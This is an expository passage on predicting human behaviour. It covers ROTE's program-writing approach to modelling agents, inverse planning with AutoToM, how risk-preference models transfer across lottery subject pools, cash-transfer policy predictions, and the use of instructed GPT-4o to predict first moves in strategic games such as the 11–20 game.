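A habit such as always using the same pot in Overcooked is hard to derive from the goal of serving soup, but easy to write down as a rule. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that much everyday behavior consists of routines like "wait for the green light, then go", which save effort for the people who follow them and for anyone predicting them. Its method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), uses a language model to write programs that could have produced a person's recent actions, then runs the programs to predict the next ones. Jha also led the Overcooked study of agents trained in many kitchens, but that study aimed to build a good partner, while ROTE tries to predict one individual.

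### From six moves to a prediction

The main test environment, Construction, is a grid of 10 by 10 squares with walls and colored blocks. At each step, an agent moves in one of four directions, interacts with a block or stays put. The language model receives the observed positions and actions, in some versions after first summarizing them in words. The prompt asks for a concise Python program that works as a finite state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a few states, such as "searching" or "carrying", and switches between them under fixed conditions. ROTE collects 30 such programs and weights each program $\lambda$ by Bayes' rule:

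$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

Here $h$ is the history of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$. The prior $p(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, which tends to be lower for longer programs. Each program predicts a single action per step. ROTE gives that action probability $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ among the others, so one slip by the person doesn't rule out a good program. If a program gets none of 20 actions right, the language model writes a replacement.

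Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor five squares long. It takes two steps left, to the wall, and then four steps right, to the other wall, where there is a block. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a correctly predicted action contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrongly predicted one a factor of 0.02. Three programs might then compare as follows:

| Program | Prior | Correct predictions | Weight after six moves |
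|---|---|---|---|
| Walk left to the wall, then right to the wall, and repeat | 40% | 6 of 6 | 67% |
| Walk left to the wall, then alternate four steps right and four steps left | 20% | 6 of 6 | 33% |
| Walk to the block | 40% | 4 of 6 | 0.03% |

Both leading programs predict that the agent will now turn back, so ROTE gives a step to the left a probability of 90%. If the agent is instead at the left wall of a corridor nine squares long, both programs predict four steps to the right but disagree about the fifth. The first predicts that the agent will continue to the far wall, and the second predicts that it will turn around. ROTE weights their predictions and gives a fifth step to the right a probability of 61% and a step back 31%, so it predicts that the agent will keep going right.

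Both programs fit the six moves, much as both of the commuter's possible rewards fit the trips on the main road. The language model's prior therefore determined which program was chosen. Both programs still give a definite prediction for the new corridor because they refer to walls and numbers of steps, whereas a clone might have learned to turn around at the fifth square.

Like ROTE, Laidlaw and Dragan's policy distribution updates the probabilities of whole policies as a person acts. But its prior is based on a known reward, so a policy that achieves nothing starts out as implausible. ROTE's prior depends on which programs a language model is likely to write, so purposeless behavior, such as pacing between two walls, can be plausible. The rules that a language model evolved for pedestrians were also programs, but each rule had to fit everyone in the data, whereas ROTE writes new programs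 for each individual.

### Inferring goals with AutoToM

The main alternative is inverse planning, which works backward from actions to the goals and beliefs that would make them sensible. It resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but usually chooses among a set of possible goals and can also infer what a person mistakenly believes. If $g$ is a goal, $b$ a belief and $X$ everything observed so far, the prediction for the next action is, in simplified form,

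$$P(a_{t+1} \mid X) = \sum_{g,b} P(a_{t+1} \mid g,b)\,P(g,b \mid X)$$

A researcher traditionally has to specify which goals and beliefs to consider. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand this work to a language model. It proposes a few values for each goal or belief, discards unlikely ones and estimates each of the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. AutoToM starts with a simple model of the person and adds variables or earlier time steps if they make the answer more certain. It scores a model $M$ with

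$$U = -H - \alpha|M|$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is the cost of each one. Suppose a woman opens an empty cupboard, and a model that contains only goals finds it equally likely that she wants a mug or a plate. The entropy is then 0.69. If adding her beliefs raises the probability of the mug to 90%, because she probably thinks the mugs are there, the entropy falls to 0.33. AutoToM keeps the belief if $\alpha$ is less than the difference of about 0.37. This score rewards confidence, which is not the same as being right.

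Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM achieved the best results on several benchmarks of questions about what people in a described scene want or believe. AutoToM can also predict actions, so Jha and colleagues used it as a baseline for ROTE. Their other baselines were behavior cloning and direct prompting (asking a language model for the next action).

### Ten scripted agents

The first tests used ten scripted agents, whose code ROTE never received. Some followed simple rules, such as pacing up and down or snaking across the grid. Three used a search algorithm to plan their paths, including one that carried green blocks toward an empty corner. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the agents' actions with three language models. Guessing at random among the six actions would be right 17% of the time.

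| Accuracy (%) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Direct prompting | 31.0 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| ROTE | 47.9 | 31.2 | 47.7 |

When the language model first summarized the agent's behavior, ROTE's best result rose to 52.2%, about one and a half times the best result from direct prompting. ROTE depended heavily on the language model's coding ability, since the general DeepSeek model did much worse than the version trained for code. All three models are small and date from 2024, so the ranking might differ with current ones.

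AutoToM's scores are poor evidence against inverse planning. An accuracy of exactly zero is far below chance, which suggests that AutoToM often failed to produce a usable answer with these models. According to the *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* repository on GitHub, the team ran a modified copy of AutoToM that could load other language models. A conventional inverse planner with a list of possible goals would have been a fairer test, at least for the agents that planned their paths, but the study didn't include one.

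The clone also did significantly worse than ROTE, even though it had trained on about 900 recorded runs of the same ten scripts. Some of ROTE's advantage may come from its programs receiving the coordinates of the agents, blocks and walls, while the clone had to learn from images of the grid.

Jha and colleagues also checked whether ROTE was merely exploiting repetition. Its accuracy correlated at 0.06 with how often an agent repeated an action and at 0.30 with how often the agent returned to an earlier state. They call both correlations extremely low, but 0.30 seems too high for that description.

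The programs were fairly long, averaging roughly 4,000 characters, and some misrepresented the agent's behavior. One published example picks up any block it finds and otherwise moves at random, although the prompt specified deterministic behavior. In another case, the language model's summary described a patrolling agent as exploring randomly.

### The same agents in a new layout

For the transfer test, the researchers showed ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior, such as patrolling counterclockwise. They then placed the same agent in a different layout and asked ROTE to predict the agent's next ten actions. ROTE used the programs and weights from the first layout, without writing new programs or receiving further observations to learn from.

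ROTE was less accurate than in the original layout, but still more accurate than cloning, AutoToM and direct prompting ($p < 0.001$ for each comparison). Jha and colleagues report that it improved on the alternatives by up to 50% across familiar and new layouts. For long forecasts, direct prompting and AutoToM took orders of magnitude more time than ROTE because they had to generate new text for every prediction, while a finished program can run for many steps without the language model.

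This is good evidence that programs can transfer a routine to a new layout, but the agents were themselves programs, so the test favored ROTE much as the first lane-merge test favored the structured model. A simple baseline that repeated the agent's recent moves would also have made the test more informative, because constant velocity predicts pedestrian movement well. The researchers did not repeat the transfer test with people, so it is unknown how well routines inferred from a person would predict that person's behavior in a layout where nobody has observed them.

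### Language-model agents doing chores

Partnr, the second environment, is a simulator of furnished homes and offices in which a robot helps with household tasks. The agents to predict were language models instructed to do tasks such as cleaning all the toys in a bedroom. They had no fixed script and could see only part of the building.

ROTE predicted only the second-to-last action in each run. It chose among 19 types of action, such as exploring, navigating or placing an object, and did not have to predict which object or room was involved. That makes the task much easier than predicting where a resident will walk next. ROTE did significantly better than all three baselines, including a clone made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on other runs. AutoToM and the clone did reasonably well when the task was to move objects, but had trouble when it was to clean things or turn them on and off.

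Here, forcing ROTE to write strict finite state machines made its predictions significantly worse. The summary in words, which had helped with the scripted agents, also made them worse, probably because the descriptions were already in words and summarizing them left out details. The best format depended on the environment. The researchers chose whether to use the summary by testing on 20% of each dataset, which would be impossible in an environment with no data.

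### People asked to follow a routine

To test ROTE on people, Jha and colleagues asked ten participants to act out each of the ten scripts in Construction for 30 actions. The participants did not see the code, so they had to rely on their own interpretation of each script. ROTE predicted their actions better than every baseline, both one step ahead and over longer stretches.

Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a participant's play and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as they were overall, and it did better on some repetitive tasks, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People were much better at predicting someone who was carrying blocks to a corner or patrolling clockwise. They had the advantage mostly where it helped to recognize what the participant was trying to do.

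These results show that ROTE can handle the variation and mistakes that people add to a routine. They are weak evidence that everyday behavior consists of routines, because the participants were asked to follow them. Someone tidying a real kitchen might switch between habits and plans, or do several things at once.

### When a routine carries over

Every morning, a woman makes tea by filling the kettle, switching it on and opening the cupboard to the left of the sink for a mug. On her first morning in a new home, she may still open the cupboard to the left of the sink, although she put the mugs in a drawer the night before. A model that represents her behavior as a routine predicts this mistake, while a planner given her goal and the location of the mugs predicts that she will go straight to the drawer.

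The planner predicts better if the new kitchen has a tap for boiling water, because the program still predicts that the person will fill a kettle, which is now pointless. If there is no kettle, the program may not predict anything sensible, while a planner can look for another way to make tea. Even the habit with the cupboard will probably last only a few mornings, after which the planner's prediction will be better.

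Code can represent goals as well as routines. Three of the scripted agents, for example, were programs that included a goal and a search for the shortest path. In *GRACE* (2026), a language model writes the reward itself as code, and an evolutionary search improves it until it accounts for expert demonstrations. The resulting code is as easy to inspect as one of ROTE's programs, but someone still has to plan with it or train a policy on it to get a prediction.

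Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit people who pursue goals with incomplete information, and that future systems could learn which kind of model a situation calls for. ROTE already has part of the mechanism this would need. If it kept updating its weights in the new kitchen, a program that predicted the woman would use the kettle would lose weight each time she used the tap. ROTE would still be wrong on the first morning, when it has no observations from that kitchen to update on.

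## Risky choices in unfamiliar lotteries

When someone moves to a new home, so much changes at once that it is hard to tell why a prediction of their behavior failed. Lotteries are simpler because researchers can put the same lotteries to new people, or change the lotteries as well, and see after which changes a model still predicts well. Andrews and colleagues compared economic models with machine learning in this way, using answers that earlier experiments had collected from 44 groups of subjects.

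In these experiments, people stated their certainty equivalent for each lottery, meaning the sure payment they considered just as good. If a woman finds a sure $40 exactly as attractive as a coin flip for $100, her certainty equivalent is $40. The models had to predict this number from the prizes and their probabilities.

### Two theories of risk

Expected utility theory assumes that people assign a value to each prize, weight the values by the probabilities and add them up. If a lottery pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise, the certainty equivalent $c$ satisfies

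$$v(c) = p\,v(z_1) + (1-p)\,v(z_2)$$

For gains, Andrews and colleagues use $v(z) = z^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the result. At $\eta = 1$ it becomes a logarithm. The only parameter, $\eta$, measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal. With $\eta = 0.5$, $100 has a value of 20, so a 10% chance of winning it has a value of 2. A certain $1 also has a value of 2, so the certainty equivalent of the gamble is $1.

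Cumulative prospect theory, which grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work, adds the idea that people distort probabilities:

$$v(c) = w(p)\,v(z_1) + \big(1-w(p)\big)\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

Gains have the value $z^{\alpha}$ and losses the value $-(-z)^{\beta}$, so there are four parameters: $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.25. If $\alpha = 0.8$, $100 has a value of 39.8, so a 10% chance of winning it has a value of 9.95, the same as a certain gain of about $17.68.

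| Lottery | Average payout | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $1.00 | $17.68 |
| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $81.00 | $69.80 |

This version of prospect theory describes someone who overpays for a small chance of a prize but is cautious when the prize is nearly certain. Expected utility with any $\eta \geq 0$ can only produce caution about gains.

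### Three measures of transfer

Andrews and colleagues treat each of the 44 subject pools as a domain, meaning an environment with its own data. A model's transfer error is its prediction error in one domain after it has been fitted in another, and they report it in dollars.

Transfer errors are hard to compare across pools, because some pools are harder to predict than others. People also disagree about what the same lottery is worth, so no model can reduce the error to zero. Andrews and colleagues therefore use two ratios. The normalized transfer error is a model's transfer error divided by the lowest error any competing method achieves when fitted to the target pool. Transfer deterioration is the model's transfer error divided by its own error when fitted to the target pool.

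Suppose we fit two models in pool A and use them to predict pool B:

| | Error in B, fitted in A | Error in B, fitted in B | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | $6 | $5 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| Random forest | $8 | $4 | 8/4 = 2.0 | 8/4 = 2.0 |

The random forest predicts better than prospect theory if we have data from pool B, and worse if we don't. Its deterioration of 2.0 means that refitting it in pool B would halve its error, while refitting prospect theory would reduce the error by only a sixth. A model that predicts badly everywhere also has a low deterioration, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that a model predicts well.

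### A forecast for a pool nobody has seen

None of these measures can be computed for an environment without human data, so Andrews and colleagues estimate them from the pools they have. They fit a model in one of the 44 pools, test it on each of the other 43, and repeat this for every pool, which gives 1,892 errors. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors form a forecast interval for the error in an unseen pool.

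The interval contains 90% of the observed errors, but the guarantee for a new pool has to be lower. With the new pool included, there would be 1,980 pairs, and the 88 missing ones could all be unusually large or small. The original paper guarantees that the interval covers the new error at least 81% of the time. Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, a dissertation by one of the paper's coauthors, gives a sharper result. For $n$ pools, $r$ of which the researcher uses for fitting, and an interval from the $1-\tau$ to the $\tau$ quantile,

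$$P(\text{new error falls in the interval}) \;\geq\; (2\tau - 1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

With $n = 44$, $r = 1$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this is 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. The interval itself is the same as before. (The dissertation also uses "normalized" for what the original paper calls deterioration.)

More pools would let us estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, but would not shrink it to a point. Some pairs of pools are less alike than others, and we don't know in advance how alike a new pair will be.

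### Forty-four subject pools

The data came from 14 papers, one of which supplied 30 pools, each from a different country. Each pool contained between 72 and 8,906 answers. The study compared the two economic theories with two machine learning methods that contain no theory of risk. The first, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions and uses each group's average answer as its prediction. The second, kernel regression, predicts mainly from the answers to similar lotteries.

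Within a pool, the machine learning methods were slightly better than the economic theories. Both methods had lower errors than either theory in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

Across pools, the order changed. The table shows the forecast intervals from the original paper, with its guarantee of 81%.

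| Method | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration | Transfer error ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 | 2.56–16.41 |
| Prospect theory | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 | 2.46–15.99 |
| Random forest | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 | 2.71–31.39 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 | 2.75–33.62 |

The lower ends are nearly identical, so any of the methods can transfer well, but they differ in how badly they can fail. The random forest predicted better than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. When it did worse, its error was up to 32.8 times as large as prospect theory's. Someone who will make many forecasts and can tolerate a few very large errors has less reason to prefer prospect theory than someone who will make only one.

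Expected utility had the lowest upper end for both ratios, although it fitted the individual pools worst and cannot represent the distorted probabilities in the example above. A theory that describes people's choices inaccurately can therefore still be fairly safe to apply to a new pool.

The comparison disadvantaged the machine learning methods in one respect, because they usually learned from a single pool. When Andrews and colleagues fitted each model on three pools at once, the random forest's interval became much narrower. It was still worse than prospect theory's, but the gap was smaller. This fits the argument that flexible models mainly need more varied data, though three pools were too few to test it properly.

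### New questions and new people

An obvious explanation is that flexible methods learn quirks of one group of people that don't hold for another. Andrews and colleagues tested this with the 30 country pools, which had different subjects but nearly the same lotteries. Subjects in 29 pools had faced the same 27 lotteries, and those in the remaining pool had faced 23 of them.

The economic theories' advantage almost disappeared. The intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods, and prospect theory and the random forest were much closer on the two ratios than in the full data. The theories had therefore helped to predict answers to new questions, but not the choices of new people. If Brazilians value a lottery differently from Belgians, a model fitted to Belgian data will mispredict Brazilians' choices whether or not it includes a theory of risk.

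Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. One group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and they fit both expected utility and a decision tree to that single answer. A second group values the same lottery at $4, so both models are off by $1. A third group values a new lottery, which offers a 10% chance of $20 and pays $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11. The tree was fit to only one answer, so it predicts $3, which is less than the smallest possible prize.

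The real data included three pools that were almost as extreme, in which every lottery had the same prizes. When Andrews and colleagues tried to predict how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory, the most useful single predictor was whether the training pool was one of these three. If it was, the forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for the other pools. These three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 6.8%, enough to strongly influence the 95th percentile. They don't explain the whole result, because the random forest's transfer errors were higher than prospect theory's at every percentile the researchers plotted, from the 5th to the 95th.

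They could also predict much of the variation in relative performance from the lotteries alone, without data on how people had answered. A model given the prizes and probabilities in both pools had 70% less squared error than a constant guess. If differences between groups of people had been the main cause of the variation, the lotteries alone should not have predicted it this well.

The explanation is also not simply that prospect theory is rigid. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025), a review by another of the coauthors, describes a test of how much the theory rules out. Researchers generate random patterns of answers and measure how closely the theory can fit them. A score of 0 means that it can fit anything, and 1 means that it fits no better than a very simple baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes,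 so its good fit to real answers is weak evidence that it describes how people think. It does provide a formula that links the answers to different lotteries, so an answer about $10 affects its prediction for a question about $20.

A flexible method has no such formula, so it needs training lotteries that cover the relevant range of prizes and probabilities. Collecting answers from more people on the same few lotteries would not help it predict choices in new ones.

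### When the next environment is not like the others

The forecast interval assumes exchangeability, which means that before we see the data, we have no reason to expect the new pool to differ from the existing pools in any particular way. This holds if all the pools are drawn at random from the same population, for example when a development agency studies randomly chosen villages in a region and then draws another from the same list. The villages can still differ greatly from each other.

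In practice, researchers often choose where to run their experiments. Andrews and colleagues cite a program to reduce household energy use, where the sites that took part early differed from later ones in ways related to how well the program worked. To allow for this, they let some kinds of pool be more common among future targets than among the observed pools, or less common, by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. They then take the highest upper limit that any such difference could produce. The new error stays below this limit with probability at least

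$$\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+\Gamma^2}$$

For the 44 pools and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee is 91% under the original assumption ($\Gamma = 1$). It falls to 85% at $\Gamma = 2$ and 59% at $\Gamma = 5$, while the limit rises. The method is therefore useful for a moderately unusual target, but of little use for one that resembles none of the observed pools.

We can compare two models even if we don't know how large the error will be in an unusual pool. For every value of $\Gamma$, prospect theory's worst-case limit was no higher than the random forest's, at every quantile from the median upward and for all three measures, so we would choose prospect theory on this criterion.

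A one-off policy change is a harder case. In McFadden's forecast for BART, nobody would treat the periods before and after the opening as random draws from the same population. Andrews and colleagues point out that their method could still apply if we had many pairs of data from before a change and the outcome after it. A new project would then count as one more draw. Pickrell's comparison of ten American rail projects was a small collection of such outcomes, but most policies people want to forecast don't have dozens of close precedents.

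### Cash transfers in Mexico and Morocco

Liang cites one other direct comparison as evidence that economic structure transfers better. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that pay poor families if their children attend school. Liang reports that structural models gave better policy recommendations in new settings than black-box methods did, but the study's results are more mixed than her summary suggests.

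Each method had to recommend which Moroccan children should be eligible for payments. It could use a full experiment from Mexico and data on Moroccan families who had received no payments. The researchers then scored the recommendations using the results of an experiment in Morocco. They valued an extra year of school at about $1,000 and compared that with payments of $90 to $150 a year. Suppose a program pays $120 a year for each enrolled child, and this raises enrollment among 100 eight-year-olds from 95 to 98. The program spends $11,760 on the 98 children to gain three years of school worth $3,000. The same kind of payment could be worthwhile for teenagers, who drop out more often.

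The four methods differed in how much theory they used and in how flexible they were:

- The simplest took the average effect for each age and sex in Mexico and applied it to Morocco. It recommended paying for 13% of the children. Compared with paying for everyone, this lowered enrollment by 3.5 percentage points but did better by 6.5 points once the researchers subtracted the costs.
- A random forest also used details such as parents, household and earlier schooling. It recommended more children and raised enrollment by another percentage point, but the extra cost outweighed the gain. Gechter and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the Mexican program, which they call "contextual overfitting".
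- A flexible structural model assumed that families weigh a child's wages against school. A payment for attending school then works like a lower wage for the child and a higher income for the rest of the family, so the model could learn from existing differences in wages and incomes. It overstated the effects and did only slightly better than paying for everyone.
- A more rigid structural model also took future years into account. It recommended paying for almost nobody.

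In this case, rigidity mattered more than economic structure. The simple averages and the rigid structural model did best, with no statistically significant difference between them, even though only the structural model contained a theory of how families decide. One of the two flexible methods that did worse also contained a theory.

The rigid model's success is also hard to interpret. The payments were barely worth their cost for any group of children in Morocco, so a model that recommended paying nobody was bound to score well, even if it had underestimated how families would respond. The structural models were also fitted to data from Moroccan families, while the random forest was trained on the effects of payments in Mexico. The ability to use local data from before a program exists is a real advantage of theory, but it makes the comparison between the methods uneven. Gechter and colleagues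 call the results preliminary. They come from one pair of countries, although the team had prepared data from seven programs.

### How far the result extends

Liang concludes that researchers need more evidence on how broadly the advantage of economic models applies. Two-prize lotteries are a favorable case for these models, because existing theories predict choices in them almost as well as machine learning does, even within a single dataset. Liang reports that the theories fall far short when people don't know the probabilities. A theory that misses much of the behavior in its own data may have less predictive power to carry over to new data. Wu's abstract describes the evidence from the 44 pools as "suggestive". Researchers have since used the same framework to study language-model agents.

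It may also be possible to combine the two approaches. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network trained first on artificial data generated by an economic model and then on real data. The theory gives the network a reasonable starting point, and the real data can correct the theory's errors, much as Yang and colleagues started their model of Overcooked players from a network that could already cook. The combined model predicted the prices of financial options substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. But option prices reflect the behavior of a whole market, so this result doesn't show whether the method would better predict how individuals value a lottery they have never seen.

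## First moves in strategic games nobody has played

In a strategic game, the outcome depends on what other players choose, so predicting a player's move requires knowing what she expects them to do as well as what she wants. In the first round of a new game, she has no earlier rounds to guide those expectations. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) predict first moves with a language model that follows written instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning. They fitted the instructions to one game and tested them on others, including a random sample from a family of 883,320 games.

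### The 11–20 game

They started from the game in Arad and Rubinstein's *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012). Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and both get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best request is 19, which earns you 39. If you expect the other player to reason the same way and ask for 19, your best request is 18, which earns you 38.

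Level-k theory classifies people by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player asks for 20. A level-1 player asks for 19, assuming that the other player is at level 0. A level-2 player asks for 18, and so on. The theory doesn't specify how many people are at each level, so a researcher has to estimate those numbers before predicting anything.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. In this game, it requires both players to randomize, asking for 20 5% of the time, 19 10% of the time, 18 15% of the time, 17 20% of the time, and 16 and 15 25% of the time each. Against such a player, asking for 19 earns 19 shekels plus a 5% chance of 20 more, or 20 on average. Asking for 18 earns 18 plus a 10% chance of 20 more, which is also 20 on average. Every number from 15 to 20 earns the same average, so neither player can gain by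 changing.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, offer a third theory. Their step-0 players choose at random, and everyone else responds to a mixture of all the lower steps, not only the one just below. The share of players who take $k$ steps is

$$f(k) = \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!}$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Values between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games, so Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 for new ones. That puts 22% of players at step 0, 33% at step 1 and 25% at step 2. In the 11–20 game, a step-1 player expects each number with a probability of 10%, so asking for 19 earns 19 + 2 = 21 on average, more than any other number. A step-2 player believes that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% ask for 19. Asking for 18 then has a 64% chance of the bonus and earns 30.8 on average.

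Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students play the game once. Other students played one of two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, asking for 20 still pays 20, but asking for any lower number pays 17 before any bonus.

| Amount requested | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
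| Equilibrium, basic game (%) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with $\tau = 1.5$, basic game (%) | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 45 | 36 | 2 |
| Students, basic game (%) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Students, cycle version (%) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Students, costless version (%) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

Most students in the basic game asked for 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to levels 3, 2 and 1. When Arad and Rubinstein later had the students explain their choices, nearly all of this group described this kind of reasoning, while those who had asked for 16 or less often said they had guessed.

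The variants are a problem for both equilibrium and level-k theory. The cycle version has the same equilibrium as the basic game, and each level still chooses the same number. Yet the share of students who asked for 19 rose from 12% to 47%. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that the new rule made 20 more attractive, so more students expected others to choose it and stopped after one step. Someone who used the mix of levels in the basic game to predict choices in the cycle version would have missed the increase.

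### Instructions that fit only one game

Manning and Horton use an invented example to show how a prediction can fit the data for the wrong reason. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Suppose people with $20 give $6, $7, $8 or $9 equally often. A language model told "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" reproduces this pattern, and one told "You are self-interested but fair" might too.

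The usual check is to fit a model to half the data and test it on the other half. Both instructions would pass, because both halves come from the same $20 game. But if the players have only $5, the first instruction requires gifts larger than the whole sum, while the second can still produce a plausible gift of $1 or $2. Manning and Horton therefore fit their instructions to one game and keep them only if they also predict human choices in games with a different structure.

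They also limit which instructions they try. Countless sentences would make a model choose numbers between 6 and 9, so a search through all of them would mostly find ones that fail elsewhere. For the 11–20 game, they wrote ten candidates, most of which describe levels of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They ran the language model GPT-4o 100 times with each candidate, letting it reason in writing before it answered. They then searched for the weights $w_\theta$ that minimize

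$$d\Big(P,\ \sum_\theta w_\theta \hat P_\theta\Big)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the students' choices, $\hat P_\theta$ is the model's distribution under instruction $\theta$, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The instruction to vary between levels 1 and 3 got 47% of the weight, and one to vary between levels 0 and 5 got 34%. Most of the rest went to choosing low numbers at random or always taking the largest certain amount. "You are Homo Economicus" got none.

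The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the students' choices, which is zero for a perfect match. The last row shows the divergence when the basic game's results are used as the prediction for every version.

| Prediction | Basic game | Costless version | Cycle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o with the weighted instructions | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
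| Same choices as in the basic game | 0 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Without instructions, GPT-4o's request was 19 in 87% of runs of the basic game, so it missed most of the variety in people's choices. With the weighted instructions, which were fitted only to the basic game, it also predicted the other two versions fairly well. These predictions were much better than those of level-k theory with a fixed mix of levels (last row), so the theory alone can't explain the success. The instructions gave GPT-4o a range of levels, and the level it used apparently depended on the rules, as it did for the students.

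### Instructions without a theory

As a control, Manning and Horton applied the same fitting procedure to three sets of instructions unrelated to strategic reasoning. The first assigned GPT-4o the role of one of 20 historical figures, and 89% of the weight went to Julius Caesar. The second assigned it one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, and all the weight went to a single type. Neither of these two sets fitted even the basic game much better than no instructions, because the model kept choosing 19.

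Each instruction in the third set was to always pick a particular number from 11 to 20. This set matched the students' choices in the basic game perfectly, because the weights could be set to the share of students who picked each number. In the other two versions, all three sets did worse than GPT-4o without instructions.

These controls show that both steps of the method matter. But nobody would expect a personality type to predict how far someone reasons ahead, so beating these controls does not show that level-k theory works better than another reasonable description of the players.

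### Four new games

GPT-4o's training data may include Arad and Rubinstein's results, so Manning and Horton also needed games without published results. They created three in which players choose a number from 1 to 10 and can earn a bonus of 10 points, with the same basic, cycle and costless rules. In a fourth game, the range was 1 to 7. They preregistered the design and collected the model's answers before 955 people recruited online each played one game.

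The weighted instructions reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without instructions. Each of the three control sets failed to improve on that baseline in at least two of the four games. This was inevitable for the always-pick-a-number set, because its instructions still called for numbers between 11 and 20.

The students' original answers are a more demanding comparison. Subtracting 10 from each turns them into predictions for the three games that run from 1 to 10. But the new players chose differently. In the basic game, for example, they most often chose 8, equivalent to 18 in the original, while the students most often chose 17. In the basic and cycle games, the language model predicted the new players' choices better than the students' answers did. Human data from a very similar game was therefore not always the best guide, although the bonus and the participants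 also differed.

### A sample from 883,320 games

Because four games that resemble the original are a narrow test, Manning and Horton defined a large family of games by varying the lowest and highest number, the size of the bonus, the points for each number and the condition for the bonus. Players might earn the bonus for choosing the same number, different numbers or numbers with an even sum. Only some of the games have an obvious best choice. In one of these, players choose from 7 to 22, receive their number plus one, and both get 2 extra points if their numbers differ by more than 4. The best choice is 22 whatever the other player does, because choosing a number low enough to create such a gap loses more points than the bonus adds.

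The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people, about three per game, to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The instructions and weights had been fitted to the 11–20 game months earlier.

They scored each method by the probability it had given to the numbers that people chose. An equilibrium often gives a probability of zero to a number that someone chooses, which would ruin its score. They therefore assumed that players follow each prediction 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random:

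$$\tilde P(y) = (1-\varepsilon)\hat P(y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.2$$

Here $K$ is the number of options. The cognitive hierarchy model is the only one without this adjustment, because it already includes random players. The table's second column shows how many times as much probability the instructed model gave to people's choices as each alternative did, using a geometric average. The last column shows how often people chose the number that each method rated most likely.

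| Method | Advantage of the instructed model | Games in which the instructed model did better (%) | Most likely number correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed GPT-4o | – | – | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times | 71.5 | 16.8 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, $\tau = 1.5$ | 1.48 times | 64.0 | 28.5 |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 times | 62.2 | 30.4 |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.22 times | 64.3 | about 9 |

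The instructed model had a significantly better probability score than every alternative. It did better than equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model under nine of the eleven bonus conditions, and was not significantly worse than either under the other two.

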